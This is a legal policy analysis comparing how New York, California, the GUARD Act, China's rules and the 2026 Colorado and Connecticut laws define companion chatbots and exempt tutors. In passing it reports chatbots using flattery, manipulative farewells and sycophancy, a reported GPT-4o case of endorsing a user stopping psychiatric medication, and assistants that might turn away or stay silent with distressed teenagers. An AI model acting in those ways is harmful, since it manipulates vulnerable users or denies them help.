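| China's Interim Measures | In force 15 July 2026 | Continuing emotional interaction | Function definition, based on what the service provides |

To compare the definitions, suppose a company sells schools an app for practising Spanish. Pupils chat with a character called Sofía, who remembers their hobbies and families. Sofía opens each session by asking pupils how they felt about something that happened that week, so that they have to use the past tense.

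### New York's three features

Article 47 of New York's General Business Law imposes light duties on operators. Under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025), they must tell users that they are not communicating with a human at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours after that. Operators must also detect expressions of suicidal thoughts and self-harm, according to the law firm ZwillGen's article *California Takes the Lead on AI ‘Companion Chatbot’ Regulation* (2025). Both duties apply regardless of the user's age.

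The scope definition, in the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2025), covers a system "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship" by doing three things:

- keeping information about earlier interactions or sessions and about the user's preferences, to personalise the conversation and prolong engagement
- asking "unprompted or unsolicited emotion-based questions" that go further than a direct reply
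- maintaining a dialogue about the user's personal matters

The word "and" joins the three criteria, so the definition covers only products that meet all of them. An app that remembers everything about its users and talks only about their private lives is not covered if it never asks about their feelings unless they bring up the subject first.

The questions are also the easiest feature to remove. A companion app could greet a returning user with "I kept thinking about your fight with your sister" instead of asking how the user feels about it, which would invite the same answer without a question. The maker could also add a switch labelled "check in with me every evening" and argue that anyone who turns it on has asked for the questions. Removing memory would hurt the product more, because users like a companion that knows them, and removing personal conversation would take away most of what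 the maker sells.

Such a redesign may not make the app safer for children, because it would remove unprompted questions but could keep manipulative farewells and flattery, which are the subject of some of the clearest experimental evidence of harmful design. Few companies would redesign a product just to avoid showing a notice, but they have more reason to do so when a bill attaches heavier duties to the same list, as California's vetoed AB 1064 did.

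Two parts of New York's definition depend on purpose. One is the phrase "designed to simulate". If a language model asks about feelings only because it learned to in training, its maker can argue that nobody designed it to. Lawyers quoted in Mondaq's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* read the definition more broadly, as including chatbots that merely act as companions. The statute supports their reading to the extent that a court can infer design from behaviour.

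The other is an exemption. New York exempts systems that businesses use solely for customer service or solely for internal purposes, but also any system "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency improvements or for research or technical assistance. A company that advertises a general assistant mainly for work could plausibly claim this last exemption, even if a teenager confides in the assistant every night. AB 1064 borrowed New York's list but changed "primarily" to "solely" in this exemption, which would have made that claim much harder.

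New York's definition is therefore more likely to cover too few products than too many, but it can still cover a harmless one. Sofía has all three features, so to fall outside the definition, the company would have to argue that the character simulates conversations but not a relationship, or that teaching Spanish is "technical assistance".

### California's capability test

SB 243 applies to a much larger set of products. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system with a natural language interface that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs". Any product built on a modern language model replies adaptively in ordinary language, so the first half of this definition excludes very little, and the law's scope depends almost entirely on the second half.

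Because SB 243 uses the word "capable", the maker's intention is irrelevant. ZwillGen contrasts this with the EU's AI Act, which depends on a system's intended purpose, and concludes that SB 243 will cover many general-purpose models. The statute also sets no minimum for how well or how often the chatbot must meet the need, and it refers only to "a user's" needs, so one lonely person who enjoys talking to a recipe assistant might be enough to bring it under the law. A court would also have to decide whether "social needs" include ordinary small talk or only something like friendship.

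The sentence continues with "including by exhibiting anthropomorphic features and being able to sustain a relationship" over multiple interactions. American courts usually read "including" as introducing examples. On that reading, a chatbot that meets social needs in some other way could qualify even if it cannot sustain a relationship. A company would prefer to read the two items as requirements, arguing that the legislature would have had little reason to list them if a chatbot could qualify without them.

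The difference would matter for a chatbot that will talk to a lonely teenager all evening but erases every conversation when the user leaves. If the items are examples, the chatbot is probably covered. If they are requirements, the answer depends on what counts as an "interaction". The chatbot sustains something like a relationship over hundreds of interactions in an evening if each exchange of messages counts as one, but it falls outside the definition if each visit counts as one, because it starts afresh every time. ZwillGen takes the broader view that a system likely qualifies if users can prompt it to show human-like qualities and it can handle a conversation of several turns. New York's definition raises the same problem because it distinguishes "prior interactions" from "user sessions" without saying how they differ.

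### The exemptions and the word "only"

Under a capability test this broad, exemptions have to do most of the work of sparing harmless products. SB 243 has three.

The first exemption covers a bot "used only for" customer service, a business's operational purposes, productivity and analysis related to source information, internal research or technical assistance. Before the bill became law, the law firm Crowell & Moring warned in *California's Chatbot Bill May Impose Substantial Compliance Burdens on Many Companies* (2025) that many bots serve one of these purposes primarily but not exclusively. Its examples of bots that might lose the exemption include shopping assistants that remember a customer's preferences, banks' "financial wellness" bots that help with stress, and "study buddy" chatbots that encourage students to persist.

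California's wording also leaves open whose use counts. New York's customer-service exemption refers to use by a business, so a customer who chats to the bot about a divorce doesn't change what the business uses it for. California's refers only to how the bot "is used". If customers' use counts, a bank could lose the exemption because of conversations it never wanted. The bank could try to prevent them by blocking every subject except customer service, so the exemption would in practice limit what the bot can discuss.

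Crowell & Moring suggests that companies consider limiting what their chatbots can do, or clearly documenting that the primary purpose is customer service or technical support. Limiting a chatbot's functions would help in California. Documentation would help more in New York, where one exemption depends on what a system is primarily designed and marketed for. It would help less in California because proof of a primary purpose does not show that a chatbot has only one.

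The second exemption covers characters in video games and explicitly limits what they can discuss. The bot must give only replies related to the game, and it must be unable to discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, or to maintain a dialogue on unrelated topics. A game whose hero is grieving for a brother might fail the mental health condition even if the dialogue stays within the plot. The word "cannot" is also hard for a language model to satisfy, since a persistent player may find a way around the restrictions. The word "maintain" is slightly more lenient, because a character that answers one question about football and then returns to the story has arguably not maintained a dialogue.

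The third exemption covers stand-alone voice devices, such as smart speakers, that neither sustain a relationship across multiple interactions nor produce output likely to elicit an emotional response. A speaker that sets timers meets both conditions, but it probably wouldn't have met the main definition anyway. A speaker that tells jokes could fail the second condition if it is read literally, because amusement is an emotional response. ZwillGen notes that the exemptions for games and devices apply only to systems that avoid emotional or sensitive subjects.

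None of the three exclusions mentions education. Sofía's maker could not claim that the app is used only for customer service or internal research, and the character can plainly meet some pupils' social needs. California's definition is therefore much more likely to cover too many products than too few.

### What changed before SB 243 passed

The exemptions in California's bill grew while its central definition stayed much the same. The July 2025 version covered systems capable of meeting social needs and exempted only bots used solely for customer service, according to the California Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *Companion Chatbots* (2025). An industry coalition led by TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce called the scope and definitions too broad. The final text also exempted other business uses, games and voice devices.

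The legislature reduced companies' duties at the same time. The July version would have required independent audits, reminders every three hours for all users, and reasonable steps to stop chatbots from offering unpredictable rewards or encouraging more use. The final law has no audits and no rule about rewards, and it requires the reminders only for users the operator knows are minors. The legislature made a broad definition more tolerable partly by requiring less of the companies it covered.

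The July committee analysis described a narrower class of products than the bill did. It called companion chatbots "specifically designed to meet users' emotional or social needs" and contrasted Replika and Character.AI with "general-purpose models like ChatGPT or Gemini". The maker of a general assistant could cite this in court as evidence that legislators never meant to cover it. But the analysis also listed a case in which OpenAI's GPT-4o reportedly endorsed a user's decision to stop taking psychiatric medication, so the committee was not thinking only of companion apps. A court would also start from the text of the statute, which says "capable" rather than "specifically designed".

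In April 2026 another committee, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, gave the opposite description. Its *Companion chatbots* (2026) states that general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Gemini "can also be companion chatbots" because many of them speak in the first person, use emotional language, can recall earlier chats and can be highly sycophantic. It adds that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promoted ChatGPT as able to "act like a friend". The committee wrote this after SB 243 became law, so it is weak evidence of what legislators intended in 2025, but it explains well why they might want general assistants covered.

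The keystroke study by Maheux and colleagues supports covering general assistants, since so many of the children who talked to a chatbot as a friend used ChatGPT. Covering a general assistant under SB 243 also places a fairly light burden on its operator. The operator must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, including referrals to crisis services, and publish the details. It must tell users that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person might be misled. When it knows that a user is a minor, it must always disclose that the chatbot is AI, give the reminders, and take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit images and direct encouragement of sexual conduct. From July 2027, it must also report to the state each year.

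The law may be more awkward for a tutoring company. Every covered operator must tell users that companion chatbots "may not be suitable for some minors", so the company that makes Sofía would have to show this warning to the schools and pupils it sells to. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, had objected in July that the warning assumes every covered chatbot is risky for minors.

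Lawsuits are the less predictable cost. Injured users can recover at least $1,000 per violation, plus lawyers' fees. TechNet's coalition feared suits if a glitch kept a reminder from appearing. The Judiciary Committee answered that a missing notice alone would not be grounds to sue, because a user must have suffered a real injury.

### A trade group asks for New York's wording

California's definition came up again in April 2026 because another bill, AB 1988, used it to impose a stricter duty on operators. If a user indicated twice within 72 hours that they intended to harm themselves or someone else, the operator would have to stop the chatbot from replying until a human moderator had reviewed the conversation. The California Broadband & Video Association opposed the bill, arguing that the definition was too broad and that the legislature should adopt New York's.

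The complaint is stronger against AB 1988 than it would have been against SB 243, because displaying a crisis line costs almost nothing, while employing moderators could be expensive. Each week, roughly 1.2 million people have ChatGPT conversations that show signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. If 1% of them were in California, that would be 12,000 people a week, and moderators would have to review the conversations of everyone who gave a second sign within three days. A small tutoring company would have far fewer such cases but would still need a moderator available when one occurred.

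New York's wording would cut these costs by excluding many of the conversations the bill was about. A general assistant could keep replying to a suicidal user without pausing if it doesn't ask unprompted questions about feelings, or if its maker markets it mainly for work. The best answer to the association may therefore be to keep California's definition and lighten the duty for small or specialised products.

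Industry groups have not always regarded New York's features as narrow. Five of them argued in their letter against AB 1064 the previous autumn that nearly the same three features might cover almost every chatbot. The two positions don't strictly contradict each other, because AB 1064 had a tighter exemption and much harsher duties. But they suggest that how broad a definition seems to a company depends a good deal on what the law would require of it and what the alternative is.

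### The GUARD Act's test of purpose

Senator Josh Hawley introduced the GUARD Act on October 28, 2025, with cosponsors from both parties. The U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026) contains the original text and the committee's replacement. The original definition of an "artificial intelligence chatbot" covers almost any software that takes open-ended input and produces replies its maker did not fully determine in advance. An "AI companion" is one of these chatbots that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "designed to encourage or facilitate" simulated friendship, companionship, therapy-like conversation or other personal or emotional contact.

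The two definitions carried different duties. Every chatbot operator would have had to require accounts, verify users' ages and disclose every 30 minutes that the chatbot was not human. If a chatbot also met the purpose test for an AI companion, its operator would have had to bar minors from using it.

To enforce such a ban, the government would have to prove what a company designed its product to do. This is easy for an app advertised as a girlfriend. For a general assistant, the evidence might include advertisements, the instructions given to the model, the personalities offered to users, and internal messages about which replies the company rewarded in training. The company controls all of this evidence. Without changing the replies teenagers receive, it can rewrite its advertisements and word its emails carefully, and its chief executive can stop calling the product a friend.

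The original bill would have let the Attorney General subpoena documents, which would help once an investigation had begun. But parents, app stores and schools could not consult those documents to find out whether the ban applied. As in the FTC's case against YouTube, much would also depend on what the company happened to put in writing.

Even full access to a company's files might not settle the matter. Engineers may train a model to be warm because users rate warm answers highly. They then know that some people will become attached to it, but knowing about an effect is different from designing for it. A prosecutor would say the training "facilitates" emotional interaction, and the company would say it was only trying to make a pleasant assistant.

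"Facilitate" also makes the purpose test wider than it first appears. The Spanish app's maker designed Sofía to simulate interpersonal interaction, since that is how the pupils practise. The chatbot definition excludes software limited to "contextualized replies" that cannot respond outside a narrow purpose, but that exclusion probably wouldn't cover a conversation partner that discusses pupils' hobbies and families. The original text could therefore have barred minors from a good language tutor while allowing them a general assistant whose maker had been careful about what its documents said. Across the whole market, the greater risk was that the text would leave out products it should cover, because general assistants have many more young users and their purpose is much harder to prove.

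### The GUARD Act after committee

The Senate Judiciary Committee replaced this definition. The committee approved the bill unanimously on April 30, 2026, according to *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). It formally reported the new text on May 11, which placed the bill on the Senate calendar, ready for a vote by the full chamber. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in January 2027.

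The new definition drops "designed to" and depends instead on how the chatbot behaves. An AI companion must simulate "a sustained interpersonal relationship or emotional interaction" in one of two ways. It can either show persistent signs of affection or attachment towards the user, or engage in "interactions involving emotional disclosures from the user". Alternatively, it can present a persistent persona and hold itself out as a sentient being, a fictional character or a social entity. The Future of Privacy Forum calls the bill "intent-based", which fits only the October 2025 version.

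This removes most of the problem of proving purpose, because an investigator can talk to the chatbot and read its replies. It also makes the definition harder to avoid than New York's. If a company stopped its companion from asking about feelings but kept the character's name and personality, the definition would still cover it, because either route is enough.

The clause about emotional disclosures is the most likely to cover general assistants. If a teenager tells an assistant that her parents are divorcing and it replies sympathetically, the disclosure comes from the user and the reply arguably simulates emotional interaction. Whether one such conversation is enough depends on whether "sustained" applies to "emotional interaction" or only to "interpersonal relationship". EFF considers the revised definition narrower than the old one but "unclear at the margins".

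The committee's version risks over-inclusion more than the original did, at least for general assistants. The committee removed the requirement to check ages for every chatbot, which spares many harmless products, but kept it for AI companions. On the day the law took effect, operators would have to freeze every existing companion account until its user proved to be an adult. If a general assistant counted as a companion, its operator could have to freeze every user's account, including those of people who only wanted help with a spreadsheet. To avoid this, a cautious company might train its assistant to turn away distressed teenagers.

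Both versions also contain feature prohibitions, enforced as criminal offences, that apply to all chatbots and so do not depend on the disputed definition of a companion. In the committee's text, a company commits an offence if it makes a chatbot available while knowing, or recklessly disregarding, that the chatbot engages minors in sexually explicit conduct or induces them to commit suicide, injure themselves or attack others. The maximum fine is $250,000 per offence, up from $100,000 in the original.

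### China's "continuing emotional interaction"

China's draft rules of 27 December 2025 covered services that simulate human personality traits, ways of thinking and communication styles and that interact emotionally with people. In *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评*, two Chinese lawyers, 贾 and 龙 (2026), identified "emotional interaction" as the basis of the definition and suggested that it might need clarifying. Almost any polite chatbot interacts emotionally to some extent, so one that apologises for a late parcel might have met the draft's wording.

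Five government agencies issued the final rules, the Interim Measures, on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. Article 2 now requires the emotional interaction to be continuing and gives emotional care, companionship and support as examples, according to *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a full translation by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa. 段, 王 and colleagues (2026) treat "continuing" as the deciding word in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, a commentary for the Chinese law firm Han Kun. They read the rules as excluding a one-off conversation with a customer-service bot and mainly targeting long-term emotional companionship.

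Unlike a capability test, Article 2 requires that a service actually provide continuing emotional interaction, not merely be able to. It doesn't matter under Article 2 whether the provider set out to build a companion. Purpose does matter to the provider's duties, because Article 10 forbids making it a goal of the service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce addiction.

The final rules also added exclusions for customer service, knowledge questions and answers, work assistants, education and scientific research, but these apply only where the service does not involve continuing emotional interaction. A company therefore cannot escape the rules by calling its companion a study aid, although English summaries can make the exclusions look like a blanket exemption for tutors. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction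 Services Take Effect* (2026) lists customer service among the areas where human-like interaction services are in use. That is consistent with the rules if some customer-service bots keep up an emotional relationship with their users, but it does not help a company work out whether its own bot does.

The definition still leaves much for officials to decide, including how many conversations make an interaction "continuing" and what share of a general assistant's conversations must be emotional before its provider counts as offering such a service. The legal scholars 董 and 汪 (2026) argue in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* that the core concepts need better definitions, and they recommend combining a general description with a list of examples.

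China's rules are more likely to cover too few products than too many. A chatbot that encourages self-harm in a single conversation with a new user has not provided continuing interaction, and a general assistant presented as a work tool may also fall outside the rules, even if some teenagers depend on it. This gap matters less than it would in an American state because, as Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains, the new rules supplement a broader regulation that covers all generative AI services offered to the public in China.

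Covering too many services also does less harm because the strictest rule applies to only some of them. Providers may not offer minors virtual partners, virtual relatives or similar intimate relationships. For other services within the definition, they need a parent's consent for children under 14 and must provide a mode for minors with options such as time limits and regular reminders of reality. The rules also encourage providers to expand into care for children and companionship for older people.

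Whether these rules covered Sofía would depend on whether a weekly question about feelings counts as continuing emotional interaction. The exclusion for education could not settle this, because it depends on the same question. If officials decided that the app was covered, its maker would have to get parents' consent for the younger pupils and add the mode for minors. The app could still teach those pupils Spanish, as long as Sofía remained a conversation partner rather than becoming a virtual sister.

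## State laws of 2026 and how they exempt tutors and other tools

The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counted about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states by November, up from 98 in 34 states in March. Far fewer became law. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists twelve states with laws on companion chatbots by September 1. The laws of New York, California and Hawaii were in force by then, while those of Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027.

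### Relationships or conversation

Most of the twelve laws cover only chatbots that have humanlike features and can sustain a relationship over multiple interactions. Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska instead base their definitions on conversation. Colorado's law covers any AI system that is open to the public and "primarily simulates human conversation and interaction", according to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026).

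The text Connecticut's governor signed belongs with the majority, although Tobey and colleagues put the state in this broader group. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) defines an AI companion as a system that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and "is able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". Unlike California, Connecticut left out "social needs" and clearly required the ability to sustain a relationship. Its definition probably excludes a chatbot that keeps no information about its users between visits, but it covers a general assistant with memory, whatever its maker intended.

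Makers of general assistants could use the word "primarily" in Colorado's law to argue that it does not cover their products. NetChoice asked the state to clarify that general-purpose productivity tools do not primarily simulate conversation. If Colorado agreed, a general assistant might avoid the law because people also use it to write code and essays, even though they do so by conversing with it. A tutoring chatbot teaches by conversation, so its maker would have a weaker argument and would probably need an exemption.

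Of the twelve laws, only Hawaii's has no exemption for business tools or other narrow products, according to Tobey and colleagues. In February, Gluck and Fryc listed Hawaii's bill among those with extensive exclusions, so the legislature apparently removed the exclusions before passing it.

### A pupil who says they are sad

A hypothetical mathematics tutor, sold to both schools and parents, can show how the exemptions differ. A 13-year-old practising fractions types that they have been sad all week. The tutor could simply go back to fractions. It could say it is sorry and suggest talking to a parent or teacher before going back to fractions. Or it could talk about the sadness for twenty minutes. If the pupil mentions self-harm, a tutor that suggests talking to an adult would also give a crisis line.

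| Exemption | Goes back to fractions | Refers the pupil to an adult | Talks for twenty minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut: used only for education | Keeps exemption | Probably keeps it | May lose it |
| Connecticut: narrow, task-specific tool | Keeps exemption | Keeps it | Keeps it, unless such talks become its main function |
| Colorado: narrow topic | Keeps exemption | Keeps it for sadness; uncertain for self-harm | Uncertain for sadness; loses it for self-harm |
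| Colorado: educational tool in a school setting | Keeps exemption | Keeps it | May lose it if the tutor's design invites such talks |
| Utah and Nebraska bills: under one million users | No effect | No effect | No effect |

A chatbot that the law covers must have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, including a referral to crisis services. An exempt tutor doesn't need this protocol, and none of these exemptions requires it to refer the pupil to anyone. Ordinary sadness would not trigger the protocol even in a covered chatbot.

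### "Only" and "solely"

Connecticut exempts a chatbot "used only for" listed purposes such as customer service, technical assistance and education, if it is not marketed to consumers as a companion. The word "only" creates the same problem as in California's SB 243, because a pupil can always use a tutor for something else. On a strict reading, the tutor would lose its exemption after one conversation about the pupil's dog. A court could avoid this by treating a kind reply as part of education, as it would be for a human teacher, but it would have more difficulty treating a nightly conversation about the pupil's parents that way.

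A separate Connecticut clause exempts a narrowly tailored educational tool "designed solely to support specific, curriculum-aligned learning objectives". The exemption depends on the tool's design, so an unexpected remark from a pupil does not affect it. But it gives the maker of an AI tutor a reason not to write a procedure for distressed pupils, because doing so would mean designing the tutor to do something besides teach the curriculum. A judge would probably treat the procedure as incidental, but a cautious lawyer might still advise leaving it out.

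The word "solely" works better in an exemption when the company can control whether the condition is met. The Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Requirements for an Operator of a Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service* (2026), the April House version of the state's bill, exempts software "used by a business solely for internal purposes". A business can ensure this by giving logins only to its staff, though it can't as easily ensure that they talk only about work.

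### Primary purpose

When an exemption depends on a product's primary purpose, the product can occasionally serve other purposes and stay exempt. Colorado's April text exempts tools "primarily designed" to help with shopping, payments, deliveries or customer service, so a shop's chatbot can sympathise with a customer whose dog has died and remain exempt.

A primary-purpose exemption applies to a product as a whole, so it can exempt a tutor that some children use mainly as a companion. Suppose that 10,000 pupils each send an AI mathematics tutor 100 messages a week about mathematics, and 500 of them also send it 200 messages a week about their private lives. Personal messages make up only 9% of the total, so the tutor would ordinarily count as primarily educational. But for those 500 pupils, two-thirds of their messages are personal.

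A company could also easily satisfy the test on paper by adding a small shop to a companion app and describing the character as a shopping assistant. If officials examined the character's conversations, they would see that it was really a companion, but the company would benefit from the exemption until then.

### Topic limits

Colorado's April text exempts software designed to give replies "relating to a narrow and discrete topic". The software must also be unable to generate sexually explicit material or to "maintain dialogue" about suicidal thoughts or self-harm.

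Sadness is not one of the forbidden subjects, so the tutor could respond kindly to the pupil and keep the exemption. If the pupil then mentioned self-harm, the tutor could probably give the number of a crisis line, since a single reply hardly counts as maintaining a dialogue. The state's draft rules, published in August, are stricter. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would require an exempt chatbot to be unable to "engage in a dialogue or conversation" about these subjects. A tutor that gave the number and asked whether an adult was nearby might lose its exemption.

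The safest course for the company would be to block the subject completely, so a child who wrote about self-harm would just be sent back to the lesson. The condition sensibly aims to prevent an exempt chatbot from counselling a suicidal child without safeguards. A clause could achieve the same aim by requiring exempt tools to give a fixed referral message and then end the discussion.

The draft rules also make it uncertain whether a tutor has a narrow topic. The test is whether a reply comes from completing a "bounded task", and the rules' examples are reporting on a purchase, answering a billing question and scheduling an appointment. Marking one sum is a bounded task, but explaining fractions to a confused pupil for half an hour is less obviously one.

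Connecticut's topic limit is easier for tutors to meet. It exempts a "narrow, task-specific tool" whose replies relate to a discrete topic or function, as long as its primary function is not to discuss mental health. A tool can qualify even if it is able to discuss other things. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* (2026) describes this exemption as narrower than similar ones elsewhere because it may exclude tools for mental health. But it is safer than Colorado's for a mathematics tutor, which can refer a suicidal pupil to a crisis line without risking its exemption.

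An exemption this broad could also cover some companion-like products. Dating advice is arguably a discrete topic, and the maker of a flirtatious dating coach would deny that the product's primary function is to discuss mental health. A teenager could still confide in the coach every evening while talking only about dating.

Colorado's exemption for games has a similar problem. The April text exempts a video game character that talks only about the game, with an equivalent exemption for theme parks. The draft rules would prevent a company from disguising a companion app by adding a token game, because officials would consider whether the chatbot is the game's primary or only component. But romance is part of the story in a dating game, so a character could tell a fourteen-year-old every day that it loves them while still talking only about the game.

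Exemptions that depend on subject matter also carry the constitutional risk that courts have found in similar clauses of social media laws.

### Who provides the chatbot and who buys it

Some exemptions depend on the organisation behind the chatbot. Colorado's April text exempts software used by hospitals and other organisations covered by federal health privacy law, when the service is for one of those organisations. This exemption is easy to check and spares hospitals a second set of rules. But a hospital could give lonely teenage patients a chatbot that acts as a close friend, and the exemption would apply regardless of what it said to them. A similar exemption for schools would apply regardless of how a tutoring chatbot responded to a sad pupil.

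Connecticut has a more complicated clause for companies that supply AI to others. It exempts a supplier to the extent that the supplier "does not solely determine" how the system reaches its users, including its specific use and interface. The clause is meant to protect a laboratory that sells a language model to a tutoring company. It could also exempt the tutoring company if each school chooses the tutor's subjects and appearance, because the company could say that it does not decide these things alone. Two businesses that design a companion app together might each make the same argument. A court would have to keep both from being exempt, perhaps by holding that whoever offers the finished app to the public is still an operator.

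Exemptions can also depend on the intended customer. Colorado exempts tools "primarily designed and marketed for commercial use by business entities" for purposes such as productivity, training and technical assistance. Under the draft rules, officials would consider whether any consumer can use the chatbot, whether the company markets it mainly to businesses, and whether it is designed for business needs. The exemption would therefore not cover an office tool that anyone can sign up for. But a teenager using a parent's work account could confide in an exempt assistant.

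This exemption fits the tutor poorly, because a public school is not normally a business entity and "training" probably means training staff. Another draft rule excludes systems that an employer offers only to its workforce through restricted accounts. A school may restrict its tutor in the same way, but pupils are not a workforce. The company would have to argue instead that it does not offer the tutor directly to consumers.

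### A million users

Two bills, Utah's HB 286 and Nebraska's LB 1083, included a user threshold in their definitions. According to Gluck and Fryc, they applied to chatbots that gave humanlike responses, were likely to have minors among their users, and had at least one million monthly active users. Utah is not among the twelve states with companion laws, and Nebraska's law came from a different bill.

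A threshold of one million monthly users exempts most small tutoring companies without requiring anyone to decide what counts as education. It also costs the state less, because officials have fewer companies to supervise. But it would also exempt a companion app with 900,000 monthly users, even if 90,000 of them were children. A company whose app had 1.2 million users could avoid the law by splitting it into two brands of 600,000, unless the law counted them together. An AI tutor might pass a million users during exams in May and fall below that number in July without becoming any more or less dangerous.

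Connecticut enacted a threshold of one million monthly users in the same Act as its companion rules, but for a different duty. Providers of public generative AI systems above that size must attach data to their systems' output showing that it came from AI. Size makes more sense as a test for this duty because a system with more users can spread more unlabelled material, whereas a companion can harm a child even if it has no other users.

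Colorado's draft rules adjust one duty to the company's size instead of exempting small companies. When officials decide whether a method of estimating age is commercially reasonable, they would consider the operator's finances and what the available methods cost. This could help a small tutoring company without exempting a small companion app, though neither company could know in advance how cheap a method the state would accept.

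### Tutors sold to families

Colorado's and Connecticut's 2026 laws both expressly exempt educational tools, but they differ on products that parents buy for home use.

The April text of Colorado's bill exempted a "narrowly tailored educational tool" designed primarily for specific and limited purposes "in a school setting", including teaching and student support. To qualify, the tool could not be designed to simulate emotional companionship or encourage emotionally dependent interaction. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* (2026) removed "narrowly tailored" but kept the reference to schools.

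A school's tutor would probably stay exempt when a pupil took it home, because the clause concerns the setting for which the company designed it. The same tutor sold to parents would have a weaker claim to that exemption. Its maker could try the narrow-topic exemption, or another that the Senate committee added for features inside larger programs. The wording of the committee's exemption doesn't make clear whether it is the feature or the program around it that must not be a conversational AI service. If it is the feature, the exemption is circular, because it exempts only chatbots that are already outside that legal category. If it is the program, a tutor inside a larger mathematics app could be exempt while an identical stand-alone tutor was not.

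Connecticut's educational exemption applies in "school or instructional settings", which could include a home where a child is practising fractions. The tool must not "provide open-ended conversational companionship". A mathematics tutor sold to parents could also rely on the exemptions for tools used only for education and for narrow, task-specific tools, neither of which mentions schools. An all-purpose homework app that invites children to talk about their day would probably not qualify for any of the three. This is close to the distinction legislators want, but it depends on courts interpreting "instructional settings" and "education" broadly.

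If an AI tutor in Colorado loses the exemption, its operator must estimate the ages of all users, tell them they are talking with AI, maintain a suicide protocol and report to the state each year. The April text set a penalty of $5,000 per violation, and each unlawful reply counted as a separate violation.

The August draft rules would also require memory to be off by default for minors. Unless somebody changed the setting, a tutor covered by the law could not remember a pupil's mistakes between sessions. An exempt tutor in a school could, so the same product might remember them at school but not at home. Colorado also forbids giving minors points or similar rewards at unpredictable intervals to increase engagement. A tutor could still award a badge after every completed chapter, but could not award badges unpredictably to keep a pupil practising.

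According to Tobey and colleagues, Georgia's law requires age estimation only where it is proportionate to the risk that users will reach features that can generate sexually explicit content. A tutor without such features would have little reason to check ages even if no exemption applied.

### Connecticut's rule for minors

Connecticut's law is not a near-ban on companion chatbots for minors, though some descriptions make it sound like one. On May 7, before the governor signed it, the law firm DLA Piper (2026) described the bill as prohibiting anyone from providing an AI companion to a person under 18 if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the companion "is capable of" various harms. Tobey and colleagues still described the law this way in September. That standard would have been nearly the same as the one in California's vetoed AB 1064.

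The main rule in the signed Act is less strict. If an operator knows or has reason to believe that a user is under 18, it may not provide a companion unless it has taken measures that "meet or exceed industry standards" to prevent the listed harms. These include romantic interactions, encouraging self-harm, violence or disordered eating, and manipulative techniques such as encouraging a child to withdraw from family and friends. The law firm Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill Into Law* (2026) dates the enactment to May 27, and the companion rules take effect on January 1, 2027.

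A general assistant with millions of users will fail occasionally even if it is very safe. Under AB 1064, those failures might have forced its maker to exclude minors. Under Connecticut's law, they would not prove a violation by themselves, because the operator could show that its safeguards were as good as the industry's.

This makes mistakes in the scope definition less harmful. A tutor covered by accident has to take precautions but can keep serving its pupils. If its makers label it clearly as AI, it may not need to give the hourly reminders, since Connecticut requires them only when a reasonable user would think the chatbot was human. Only the attorney general can enforce the companion rules, so a tutoring company does not face private lawsuits under them.

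The weakness is that the industry has no settled standard for preventing harms such as "inappropriate emotional dependence", a term the Act leaves undefined. The standard could be low if officials compare companion apps only with one another. But most of the general assistants in the crisis audit by Liao and colleagues behaved far better than the companion apps, so if officials use the best general assistants as the comparison, many companion apps might have to improve a great deal before they could serve minors.

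### Colorado's draft rules

Colorado's governor signed the state's law on May 29, 2026, according to the legislature. The law does not require the attorney general to write rules about chatbots, but the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* (2026) explains that the office considered such rules useful for clarifying companies' duties.

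An educational tool can lose its exemption if it is "designed to simulate emotional companionship", so the August draft's interpretation of that phrase is the part that matters most to tutors. Officials would weigh all the circumstances, including whether the chatbot personalises its dialogue, lets users give it a name and appearance, or remembers their preferences and past conversations, and whether the company encouraged flattery and simulated empathy or failed to address them. The phrase looks like a test of purpose, but this interpretation brings it closer to a definition based on features, so the state would not need direct evidence that the company intended to build a companion.

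A good tutor can have many of the same features. It may use a pupil's name, remember past mistakes and stay patient and uncritical after a fifth wrong answer. The draft does not give the factors fixed weights, so the tutor's maker would face the same uncertainty as a company applying COPPA's list.

Officials deciding whether a tool encourages emotional dependence would also consider whether it directs users to support in the real world, and whether the company tests that safeguard. Telling a sad pupil to talk to a parent therefore strengthens a tutor's claim to the educational exemption. But if the pupil is suicidal, the same reply could weaken its claim to the narrow-topic exemption. A company that sells its tutor to schools can choose the educational exemption and have the tutor refer the pupil to help without risking that exemption. If the tutor is sold to families, the company may have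 only the narrow-topic exemption, which gives it a reason to have the tutor say nothing.

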